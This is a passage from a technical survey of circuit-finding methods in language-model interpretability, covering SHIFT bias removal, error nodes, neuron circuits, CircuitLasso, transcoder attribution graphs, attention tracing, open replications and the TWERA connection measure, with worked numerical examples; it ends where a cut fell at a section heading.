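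To apply SHIFT, the researchers computed a feature circuit for the classifier's accuracy on the training data. The circuit contained 67 features in Pythia-70M and 46 in Gemma-2-2B. A person looked at the text that activated each feature and the words it promoted, and judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant to the profession. One of these responds to female-related words and promotes "husband". The researchers set the irrelevant features to zero and, as an optional last step, retrained the classifier's final layer on the same biased data.

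The table shows percentage accuracy on the balanced set. The "gender" columns show how often the classifier's output matched the person's gender, where 50 is ideal. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any removal | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
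| Random features removed | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| Neurons removed, chosen using balanced data | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

With retraining, SHIFT almost matched a classifier trained on balanced data, without using any examples that separated gender from profession. Removing the same number of random features had no effect, so the choice of features mattered. Removing neurons worked badly even with the balanced labels, because the neurons most involved in gender were also useful for recognising professions. Without retraining, SHIFT damaged the Gemma classifier more than the Pythia one. On Gemma, a rival method that describes each biography by its similarity to 20 chosen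 keywords scored 90.2%, better than SHIFT without retraining.

These results are strong evidence that the selected features carried the gender signal the classifier relied on. They provide little evidence about the edges, because the person who applied SHIFT judged features one by one and could have worked from a ranked list.

### What the error nodes carry

The circuits in the agreement experiments include error nodes, which nobody can interpret. An error node is also much larger than a feature. In Pythia-70M it is a vector of 512 numbers, but it counts as one node in the circuit's size. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison with neurons unfair, so they repeated the faithfulness test without error nodes. Removing the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs did moderate damage. Removing the residual stream's error nodes as well severely disrupted the model and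 made the maximum faithfulness much lower, however many features the circuit contained.

Their measurements of the SAEs suggest why. When they replaced a residual-stream vector in Pythia-70M with its SAE reconstruction at a single layer, the model's average prediction loss rose by 0.24 to 0.58, depending on the layer. The rise was 0.06 to 0.15 for MLP outputs and 0.01 to 0.05 for attention outputs. An error in the residual stream can affect everything the model has computed so far, whereas an error in an MLP or attention output affects only what that layer adds.

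Marks and colleagues observed informally that the share of the total effect falling on error nodes was generally smaller for better SAEs, and they suggested using it to measure SAE quality. A large share may therefore reflect the SAEs rather than the model. The model needs the features for this task, since ablating a few of them destroyed performance even when every error node stayed in place. But the features are not enough to reproduce the model's behaviour without the errors.

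### Circuits made of neurons

Neurons have no reconstruction error, so they would be preferable to sparse features if circuits made of them were small. Arora, Wu and colleagues argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that these circuits are small, and that earlier comparisons used the wrong neurons. Marks and colleagues applied the word "neuron" to any single entry of an activation vector, including the vectors that attention and MLP layers add to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues instead used the numbers between an MLP layer's two matrices, which are neurons in the usual sense. The nonlinear function acts on each of these numbers separately, which makes individual ones more likely to become meaningful during training. Each entry of the layer's output, by contrast, mixes all of them.

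On the agreement tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, integrated gradients found circuits of true neurons about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output entries, though still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Another attribution method, RelP, closed the remaining gap. RelP computes the gradient as if certain quantities, including the attention weights and the factors that rescale the residual stream, were constant at their values on the current prompt. It needs one backward pass, while integrated gradients needed ten. With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons had almost perfect faithfulness and completeness. The evaluation used the original model, so these scores don't depend on whether it is realistic to treat those quantities as constant.

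This result undermines the argument that a small circuit requires a learned dictionary, but it is less damaging to the argument that a readable circuit requires one. The count of 200 isn't directly comparable with the 100 nodes in Pythia, because the model is different and these circuits include only MLP neurons. The attention layers keep working normally while the experimenter ablates the MLP neurons outside the circuit, whereas the circuits of Marks and colleagues had to include attention features too.

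Arora and colleagues examine readability using a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Through tracing, they found 257 neurons with high attribution. They picked 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling the activations of five groups changed the model's top answer as expected. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. Scaling the sixth group, "state", did not change the top answer. For most of 50 such questions, scaling one "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

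The effects are real, but the diagram omits more than nine tenths of the neurons found by tracing. The researchers chose which neurons to show based on their descriptions, and chose a separate scaling factor for each group. They concede that a reasonably comprehensive neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily. The feature circuit whose readable version had a faithfulness of 0.21 presented much the same difficulty.

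They also evaluated connections, starting from the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores. They ranked the edges, kept the strongest, and dropped any neuron that had lost all its incoming or all its outgoing edges. Scoring edges by direct effect worked better than scoring them by the effect through all routes, which supports the decision to hold intermediate nodes fixed. Faithfulness passed 80% with about 100,000 edges. Nobody could read a diagram with that many edges, so the connections between neurons may be complicated even where a few hundred neurons are enough.

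### Tracing single prompts in GPT-2 small

In a post on the online forum LessWrong, David reports a less favourable experience with feature circuits. He reimplemented the method of Marks and colleagues for GPT-2 small and applied it to five individual prompts. For each prompt, he looked at the feature with the largest estimated effect on the prediction and the words it promoted. He reasoned that if the last step before the output doesn't explain the output, earlier steps can't either.

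| Prompt | Model's top prediction | What the top feature promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright (C | A closing parenthesis, 82% | Closing parentheses and forms of "be" |
| The biggest name in basketball is Michael | Jordan, 81% | Surnames of various Michaels |
| Make America Great | Again, 95% | Capitalised transition words |
| To be or not to be, that is the | question, 6% | "Question" |
| Good morning starshine, the Earth says | hello, 9% | No match with the prediction |

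David counts two successes, the parenthesis and "question" features, but even for these, the connections didn't help. He listed the three strongest upstream influences on each feature. In both lists, one was a feature for casual exclamations and the other two had no clear meaning. The exclamation feature and one of the unclear features were the same for both prompts, although the prompts have nothing obvious in common.

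Five prompts are too few to estimate a success rate, and the standard is strict. A feature for surnames of people named Michael is a sensible part of an explanation of "Jordan" if another feature represents basketball, and a model that adds up many contributions need not have one feature that determines the answer. The agreement experiments also used paired prompts, so a feature equally active on both members of a pair scored zero. Here, each prompt was used alone with a baseline of zero, so any feature that supports the prediction can score highly, even one active on almost all text. This difference probably matters, and it may explain why the same features turned up for unrelated prompts.

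The criticism therefore applies most directly to circuits computed without pairs, such as the thousands that Marks and colleagues generated automatically. It also shows that much of the agreement circuits' clarity came from the choice of task. A contrast between "is" and "are" isolates one grammatical decision, but for most text nobody knows in advance which contrast to use. David blames the SAEs, each of which describes a single point in the model, and expects cross-layer transcoders to do better.

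### One circuit for a whole task

CircuitLasso, the method that *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* introduced in June 2026, dispenses with interventions and gradients. It records feature activations on many prompts and uses regression to predict each feature from the features in an earlier layer. If Z₁ holds the activations at the earlier layer and Z₂ those at the later one, it looks for the weights W that minimise

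‖Z₂ − WᵀZ₁‖² + λ × (sum of the absolute values of W)

The second term is the *lasso* penalty, which sets most weights to exactly zero. The nonzero weights are the circuit's edges. The regression uses all the prompts together, so it produces one circuit for the whole task.

CircuitLasso was first tested on small transformers built to contain a known circuit, so the edges it missed or wrongly added could be counted. Over 17 tasks, it averaged 3.16 such errors and took 16 seconds per task, while a leading method based on integrated gradients averaged 2.98 errors and took 49 seconds. The paper describes this as efficiency at equal accuracy, but accuracy was low for both methods. On the 16 synthetic tasks, most of which had only two to four true edges, CircuitLasso found 40% of the true edges on average and the other method found 49%.

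The regression uses only recorded activations, so its edges are evidence of association. In the toy network, it could connect C to the output as easily as B, since the two are always equal. In a real example, a circuit learned from GPT-2 small on 8,551 sentences that linguists had marked as grammatical or not linked a feature for "hunger" and "thirst" to a later feature for words ending in "-self". The paper treats this link as spurious and suggests that the two ideas just occurred together in the data, which includes sentences such as "He said that himself was hungry." It also warns against reading the edge weights as exact causal effects. It tests the edges by removing them from the regression model, not from GPT-2. Only its tests of nodes intervene on the language model itself, and in those tests the circuits scored about as well as those found with gradients.

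CircuitLasso also did well at classifying professors and nurses. It needed only the features at one layer of the model, ranked by their weight in a sparse classifier. A person again picked out the gender-related ones and set them to zero. With retraining, accuracy on profession for Pythia-70M was 94.2%, compared with 93.1% for SHIFT, and selecting the features took 37 seconds, compared with SHIFT's 258. A method that uses no edges between layers can thus match SHIFT, which confirms that SHIFT's success is evidence about features and not about edges.

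A circuit for a whole task shows what the model does regularly, because averaging over prompts removes the quirks of individual sentences. The agreement circuits of Marks and colleagues are also averages of this kind, although they rely on estimated interventions. However, averaging can merge mechanisms that the model never uses together, as may happen with the two routes to "to", and it can hide a feature that helps on some prompts and hurts equally on others. A circuit for a single prompt avoids both problems and can include steps that occur nowhere else in the data, but it doesn't show whether the model would work the same way on the next prompt. With CircuitLasso, one can compromise by multiplying the weights learned from the whole task by the activations on the prompt of interest. This shows which of the general associations are active on that prompt, but it can't reveal a step that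 is specific to it.

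## Attribution graphs built from transcoders

Marks and colleagues scored the connections in their circuits with gradients taken through the model's own MLP layers, so each score is an estimate that holds only for small changes. With transcoders, researchers can calculate the connections on a given prompt exactly. However, the calculation describes a stand-in for the model, so they then have to check whether the original works the same way.

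### Why transcoders make influence linear

The direct contribution of one transcoder feature to another at the same token is the first feature's activation times a fixed number. Dunefsky and colleagues extended this calculation to features at different tokens, where an attention head has to carry the information. The contribution is then the first feature's activation, times the weight the head gives to that feature's token, times a fixed number that depends on the head's matrices and the two features' directions. Suppose a feature has activation 2 on one token, a head gives that token a weight of 0.5, and the fixed number is 0.6. The contribution is 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. Doubling the activation doubles the contribution if the attention weight stays at 0.5.

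In the real model it might not stay there, because attention weights depend on the same stream vectors that features write to. The calculation is linear only if one *freezes* attention, treating its weights as constants with the values they have on this prompt. Most transformers also divide the stream vector by a measure of its size before each layer reads it, and this divisor must be frozen too. The only remaining nonlinear step turns a feature's total input into its activation.

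To find a circuit, Dunefsky and colleagues start from a late feature, keep the earlier features that contribute most to it, and repeat the process for each of those.

### Cross-layer transcoders and the replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic built on this method in March 2025. Their main change was to use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features each write to several layers. If xₖ is the stream vector that the MLP in layer k reads, the CLT computes

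zₖ = JumpReLU(Wₖxₖ)

ŷₖ = D(1→k)z₁ + D(2→k)z₂ + … + D(k→k)zₖ

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The vector zₖ holds the activations of the features that read at layer k, and the columns of D(1→k) are the directions that layer 1 features write at layer k. Training minimizes the squared difference between ŷₖ and the MLP's real output, summed over all layers, plus a penalty that keeps few features active. When a model strengthens the same information in several successive layers, a CLT can represent all of those steps with one feature, which makes the graphs shorter and easier to read.

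The largest CLT for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active per token, and its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 would take about 3,800 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

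The *replacement model* uses the CLT's reconstruction in place of every MLP layer, while its attention layers run normally. With the largest CLT, the replacement for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test left out the easiest predictions by using only prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident. Reconstruction errors also accumulate, because an error in one layer changes the input to all later layers.

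### A replacement model for a single prompt

The stand-in disagrees with the model on half of these prompts, so it is a poor basis for explaining any one of them. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local replacement model* for each prompt. At every layer and token, they add a constant error term equal to the difference between the MLP's real output and the CLT's reconstruction. They also freeze the attention weights and the divisors. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, the result behaves identically to the original model only on that prompt, because the error terms are specific to it.

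As with any sparse dictionary, the error terms correct whatever the CLT gets wrong, so the exact match is not evidence that the CLT is good.

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms, and the logits of the likeliest next tokens. The edge from a source feature s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

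where a(s) is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the *virtual weight* between the two. The virtual weight adds up every route from s to t that runs along the residual stream or through frozen attention heads without passing through another feature. If the direct route contributes 0.3 per unit of activation and a route through one head contributes 0.2, the virtual weight is 0.5, and a source with activation 2 has an edge of weight 1.

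The edges into a feature add up to its total input, so they fully account for its activation. One backward pass from a target gives all its incoming edges, as Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *circuit-tracer*, which describes their open-source version of the method. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so tracing stops at them.

For the toy network at x = 1, this method would draw the input passing through A and then B to the output, which is the route the network takes. C would have no outgoing edge. D would not appear because it is inactive, so someone relying on the graph would wrongly predict that setting B to 0 lowers the output. A graph can therefore be correct about the unedited computation and not predict the effect of an edit.

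Omitting inactive features can also hide part of the unedited computation. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known people and known answers suppress a group of "can't answer" features. Explaining why the model answers a question requires explaining why these features are off, but a standard graph leaves them out. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about a known name, Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented one, Michael Batkin.

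### Measuring influence and pruning the graph

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is to find the nodes that most affect the output. A node can affect the output through many paths of different lengths, and the method adds up the effects along all of them.

Suppose a logit receives +3 from feature F and −1 from feature G. F receives 2 from a token and 2 from an error node, and G receives 1 from the same token. The method first takes absolute values and divides each node's inputs by their total. The logit then gets 0.75 of its input from F and 0.25 from G, F gets half from the token and half from the error node, and G gets everything from the token. Let the matrix A hold these shares, with one row per target and one column per source. The matrix A² then gives the strength of all two-step routes, A³ that of all three-step routes, and so on. Their sum is the influence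 matrix

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. In the example, the token's influence on the logit is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625, and the error node's is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. If the graph includes several logits, the method averages over them, weighted by their probabilities.

Because influence is calculated from absolute values, it measures how much a node is involved but not whether it raises or lowers the logit. The token raises the logit through F and lowers it through G, and both paths add to its score.

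The matrix also yields two measures of how much the errors matter. The *replacement score* is the share of influence that comes from tokens rather than error nodes, which is 0.625 in the example. The *completeness score* is the average share of each node's input that does not come from errors, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. In the example, the logit has a share of 1 and a weight of 1, F has a share of 0.5 and a weight of 0.75, and G has a share of 1 and a weight of 0.25. The completeness score is therefore (1 + 0.375 + 0.25) / 2, or about 0.81.

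*Pruning* keeps the most influential nodes, enough to cover about 80% of the total influence, and then keeps the edges that cover about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves one node in ten and one edge in 500. For one prompt about an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70, and a setting that pruned less left 236 nodes and a score of 0.87.

Pruned graphs often contain hundreds of nodes, so researchers group similar features by hand into *supernodes*. In the "National Digital Analytics Group" example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. They form one group because only the first letter of "digital" matters for the acronym "DAG", and all three influence the same later features. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph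 Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a pipeline that forms such groups. The paper compares edits to these groups with edits to random features matched by number and layer.

Grouping by hand involves judgement, because the right grouping depends on the claim the researcher wants to illustrate. In their final diagrams, Ameisen and colleagues deliberately left out features that are necessary but uninteresting, such as those that recognise a maths problem. They also chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour these diagrams explain. The scores above therefore apply to the full or pruned graph, not to the simplified diagrams that most readers see.

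### Adding 36 and 59

The clearest example is the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with 95. Arithmetic is convenient because researchers can record each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see exactly which sums activate it. These recordings corrected several labels that the researchers had based on ordinary text. For example, they had labelled one feature as detecting sums ending in 5, but it is actually active when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9.

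In the graph, early features pick out the last digit of each number and its approximate size. From there the computation splits into routes that run in parallel:

- The *ones-digit route* combines "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" in a lookup feature, written _6 + _9, which activates features for sums ending in 5.
- The *magnitude route* combines rough sizes, such as "about 30" and "about 59", into an estimate that the sum is near 92. Ameisen and colleagues divide it further into a path of low precision and one of moderate precision.

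Features for sums ending in 95 combine the two results, neither of which is enough alone to determine the sum. If the estimate narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers, such as 88 to 97, only 95 ends in 5.

The lookup features provide a necessary intermediate step, because no feature could detect a particular sum directly from the two numbers. Suppose a feature adds one contribution from each number and is active when the total is positive. If it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the four contributions together are positive. The sums 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so the feature must also be active for at least one of them, even though neither equals 5.

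To test the graph, the researchers multiplied the activations of one group at a time by −1 in the original model.

| Group given a negative sign | Result |
|---|---|
| Ends in 6 | The ones-digit route was suppressed and the magnitude route mostly unaffected; the model answered 98 |
| Ends in 9 | The same routes were affected; the model answered 91 |
| Approximate size of either number | The magnitude route was suppressed and the ones-digit route unaffected |
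| _6 + _9 lookup | The likely answers spread over a range of about 5 |
| Sum ends in 95 | The likely answers spread over a wider range |

Adding the digit that wasn't suppressed to itself could explain only one of the model's two answers. With the 6 suppressed, 9 + 9 = 18 would give the final 8 in 98. With the 9 suppressed, 6 + 6 = 12 would give 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise taking such numerology "with a grain of salt".

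The graph predicts that disturbing the ones digit will leave the magnitude mostly intact, and both answers fit that prediction because they stay in the nineties. It does not predict which digit will replace the 5. The experiments are good evidence for two partly separate routes, but weaker evidence of exactly what happens within each.

The connections seem to hold for other sums too. When the researchers calculated the virtual weights among features active on at least ten of the 10,000 sums, most of the connections made sense. For example, lookup features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 both feed features for numbers ending in 5. Across all text, the raw virtual weights are much harder to interpret, because many large ones connect features that are never active together.

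### Testing the graph on the original model

An attribution graph is a hypothesis about the original model, based on the structure of its stand-in. Ameisen and colleagues tested such graphs in several ways, mostly on the 18-layer model.

The first measure is how much of the graph comes from errors. The table gives the scores for one prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". Each graph used default pruning and 10 million features.

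| Features from | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are almost equal, but the replacement scores differ widely because errors multiply along a path. If features account for 80% of the input at each step, they account for 64% after two steps and 41% after four. Paths between features from per-layer transcoders tend to have more steps. A high score shows only that the features account for the replacement model's computation without much help from error terms.

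In the other tests, the researchers edited the original model. On 20 prompts, they ablated each feature in the graph and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. A feature's influence on the logits predicted the size of this change better than its activation or its direct edges to the logits. They also measured how much ablating one feature changed the activation of each later one. The rank correlation between this change and the influence in the graph was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both ranked the pairs of features in the same order.

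This is a strong result, but it is less impressive than it looks for two reasons. Influence has no sign, so the comparison ignored whether the later feature went up or down. Also, with attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on the next follows from the same fixed weights in both models, so an edit almost has to confirm it. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the informative test is whether the knock-on effects occur. If the graph has A exciting B and B exciting C, suppressing A will reduce B more or less automatically, so the edit is informative only if C is measured too.

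A more general test is to make the same edit in the local replacement model and in the original, with attention frozen in both, and compare how the residual stream changes. One layer after the edit, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The normalised squared error was about 0.4. Both measures got much worse over later layers. The changes came to differ more in size than in direction, possibly because the replacement model's divisors are frozen and so can't limit a vector's growth. Larger dictionaries reconstruct better, but they made the match slightly worse in direction and clearly worse in size, so better reconstruction did not bring greater mechanistic faithfulness.

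Individual case studies such as the addition example can succeed despite these results because their tests are less demanding. Researchers edit whole groups of features, check only whether other groups become more or less active, and usually report the range of layers where the edit had the largest effect. The evidence therefore supports short chains of coarse steps much better than precise predictions across many layers.

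### What frozen attention leaves out

An attribution graph shows what an attention head copies from earlier tokens, but not why the head attends to those tokens. The intervention experiments also keep attention frozen, so they can't reveal this omission.

For some prompts, choosing where to attend is the whole computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but doesn't show how the model identified B as the correct option. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases where this omission made their graphs "essentially useless".

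Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, supplied much of the missing explanation of attention. An attention head computes a score for each pair of tokens, and the softmax formula turns these scores into attention weights. If q is the stream vector at the token that is attending and k is the one at the token it might attend to, the score is qᵀWk, where W is a matrix specific to the head. Writing q and k as sums of features splits the score into one term for each pair of features. For instance, if one feature has activation 2 in q, another has activation 3 in k, and W connects them with strength 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3 to the score.

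Transcoder graphs make it hard to work out which attention heads carried a given edge. If a model has ten heads per layer and two features are five layers apart, information can go through any head or straight along the residual stream at each layer, which gives 11⁵, or about 160,000, routes. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. But this gives up the main advantage of transcoders, because the edges now pass through the model's own MLP layers, so they are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt at hand.

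It explained both failures. In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers stopped these heads from matching the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", the model predicted generic aunt names instead. They had to edit 3–10% of all heads to get this effect, but fewer than half as many if they froze the attention of the rest. They suspect that other heads compensate when their attention isn't frozen, like the backup name movers in GPT-2 small.

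In the multiple-choice question, the heads attend to tokens that carry "correct answer" features, and moving these features to another option shifted the model's answer. How the model recognises 1945 as correct remains unclear, because error nodes obscure the inputs that come from other tokens.

The method also revealed an unexpected mechanism. When the model is asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads attend from the colour to "banana" if the two fit, and others do so if they clash. The model does not seem to recall the banana's colour first and then compare. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

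Softmax normalizes a head's attention scores across tokens, so a head may attend to one word mainly because its scores for the others are low. Researchers still have to look for such cases by hand. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues added SAE features for the outputs of attention layers to their graphs. This helped less than they expected, since one could often guess the new features from the old graph, and it could not explain where heads attend. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* presents a method from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University that adds attention nodes to the graphs, and offers it for the open model Qwen3-1.7B.

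Another option is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further so that its heads attend to fewer tokens. Accounting for 90% of an edge then took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens on average. But the simpler graphs describe the retrained model, and the original may work differently.

### What open replications found

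Several groups have rebuilt the method for open models. Hanna and colleagues reproduced one of the best-known Claude 3.5 Haiku results in the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. Given "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the model gave "Austin" a probability of 44%. The graph contained features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin". The researchers multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set California features, found on a matching prompt about Oakland, to ten times their original value. The probability of "Sacramento" rose to 30%, and that of "Austin" fell to 9%.

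This edit shows that the features for a state can determine which capital the model names. Like other strong edits, it is weaker evidence about how much the unedited answer depends on those features.

Replications have reached similar or higher scores. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for training CLTs, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The scores for the "telephone" prompt are lower, but they come from a different model and from pruned graphs, in which removed nodes count as errors.

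Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Decode and Goodfire also published a joint report. In its section on replications, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen say that many of the original findings were reproduced, though some parts of the graphs were missing or impossible to interpret. Other contributors found that CLTs generally did better than per-layer transcoders, even with the same number of parameters. Making the stand-in imitate the model's output more closely did not improve its graphs. Extra training on one set of transcoders for GPT-2 brought its output probabilities closer to the model's, but lowered the replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705.

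Whether transcoders beat the model's own neurons is less certain. Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder clearly outperformed neurons whose weak activations were set to zero. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) instead used RelP, the attribution method that gave Arora and colleagues small neuron circuits. With 10 to 100 active units, Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than neurons, but TopK transcoders, another common type, did not.

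Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies a harder test, whether the method recovers a mechanism that researchers had already found by other means. It uses the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which GPT-2 small should complete with a number above 11. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien traced this ability to MLP neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire trained a CLT with about 590,000 features. The resulting replacement model's top token matched GPT-2 small's 59% of the time. Goodfire then examined the features with the strongest effects on the answer.

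Many of the features were relevant. Several promote large numbers, and in ordinary text they activate most strongly just before the larger number in a series. But the features only partly matched the known neurons. The top feature for the answer "18" promotes years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 1790. Another affects the output only when the starting year is 11, which looks more like a memorised case than a comparison. A third promotes even numbers after odd ones and is also active in phrases such as "pros and cons".

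It is hard to tell whether this untidiness comes from GPT-2 or from the CLT. Goodfire chose the features from a single prompt, while the 2023 study averaged over many, which could have removed some of the odd features. Goodfire also considered only each feature's direct effect on the output, and did not edit any features to test whether the model relies on them.

In the joint report, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe a more general reason to expect such fragments. Transcoders can "shatter" the geometry of a model's representations because they are trained to preserve the information in those representations, but not their shape. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry. The attribution graphs for addition instead show lookup features for particular combinations of digits. Both descriptions could fit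 every individual sum, but only the helix would explain why the lookup features are arranged as they are. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen call the graphs "execution traces", which can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

Attribution graphs sometimes fail to trace a behavior to its cause. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not find out what had triggered the refusal. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the companion paper that applies the method to the same model, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published case studies come from that quarter. Only further edits to the model can show how often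 the explanations that satisfied them were correct.

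## What a feature's connections add to a test of that feature

Researchers check an attribution graph by editing the model. The connections between features can also help predict which edits will have an effect. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) tried this on features that the usual descriptions fail to tell apart, and reported it in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of informal notes from Anthropic. Results in the collection are meant to be treated like those a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

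### Two features for green

Researchers usually describe a feature by the text on which it is most active and by its promoted tokens, the ones whose logits it raises most through the model's output matrix. When Goel and colleagues asked a model "What is the color of grass?", several CLT features for green became active. Two of them looked almost the same, since both were most active on computer code about the colour green and their top promoted tokens all related to green. They were also in similar middle layers and active on the same token of the prompt. But inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect.

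The two features differ in which later features they influence. The one that changed the answer feeds features for naming colours in several languages and in code, including one that promotes the word "green". The other mostly feeds features for hex codes, strings such as 00FF00 that specify colours on web pages. Some of these features predict the next digits of a code, and others respond to commands that set a colour.

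This suggested a second experiment. A feature that is used for hex codes should matter when the answer is a hex code, so the researchers asked the model "What is the hex value of green?" Inhibiting the hex feature changed the model's answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

This result is more informative than most successful edits because the feature had just failed one test, and its connections predicted where it would pass another. It also shows that the failure on the grass question was specific to that prompt. Inhibiting the colour-naming feature and checking the hex answer would make the case stronger. If the answer stayed the same, both features would be specialised, but if it changed, only the hex feature would be.

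### Ranking a feature's connections

An attribution graph covers one prompt, and Goel and colleagues wanted to know what a feature influences across all kinds of text. They started from virtual weights, but counted only the direct route along the residual stream at a single token, which is the same on every prompt:

V(i→j) = (sum of the directions that feature i writes before feature j's layer) · (direction that feature j detects)

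But nearly every pair of features has some virtual weight, because superposition makes their directions overlap whether or not the overlap is useful. For example, with three arrows 120 degrees apart, a feature that writes along one has a virtual weight of −½ to any feature that detects either of the others. *Interference weights* are virtual weights that don't improve the model's predictions and may make them worse. Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games, and many led to features with no clear relation to games.

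A positive weight between two features that are never active together has no effect in practice. Ameisen and colleagues therefore multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how active the two features are together. They call the result *target-weighted expected residual attribution*, or TWERA:

TWERA(i→j) = E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ] × V(i→j)

Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the activations of the two features, and E is an average over the tokens in a large text sample. The fraction is the average activation of feature i, with each token weighted by the activation of feature j. This gives little weight to tokens where j is only slightly active, which is useful because weak activations are often hard to interpret.

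Suppose that on four tokens feature i has activations 2, 4, 0 and 0, feature j has 1, 3, 0 and 0, and feature k has 0, 0, 5 and 5. The virtual weight is 0.2 from i to j and 3 from i to k. For j, the fraction is (2 × 1 + 4 × 3) / (1 + 3) = 3.5, so TWERA is 0.2 × 3.5 = 0.7. For k, TWERA is 0 because i and k are never active together. Feature j therefore ranks above k by TWERA, although its virtual weight is one fifteenth as large.

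With this ranking, many more of the game feature's top connections made sense. But in the same example, Ameisen and colleagues found that many extremely small virtual weights get a high TWERA, so the ranking depends heavily on which features tend to be active together, and that is an unreliable guide to what an edit will do.

TWERA also handles inhibition badly. If the weight from i to k were −3, feature i might be the reason k is off, but TWERA would still be 0. For example, the better features for known people suppress the "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the less of this suppression TWERA can detect. The measure also leaves out anything that attention heads carry from one token to another.

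### How common interference is

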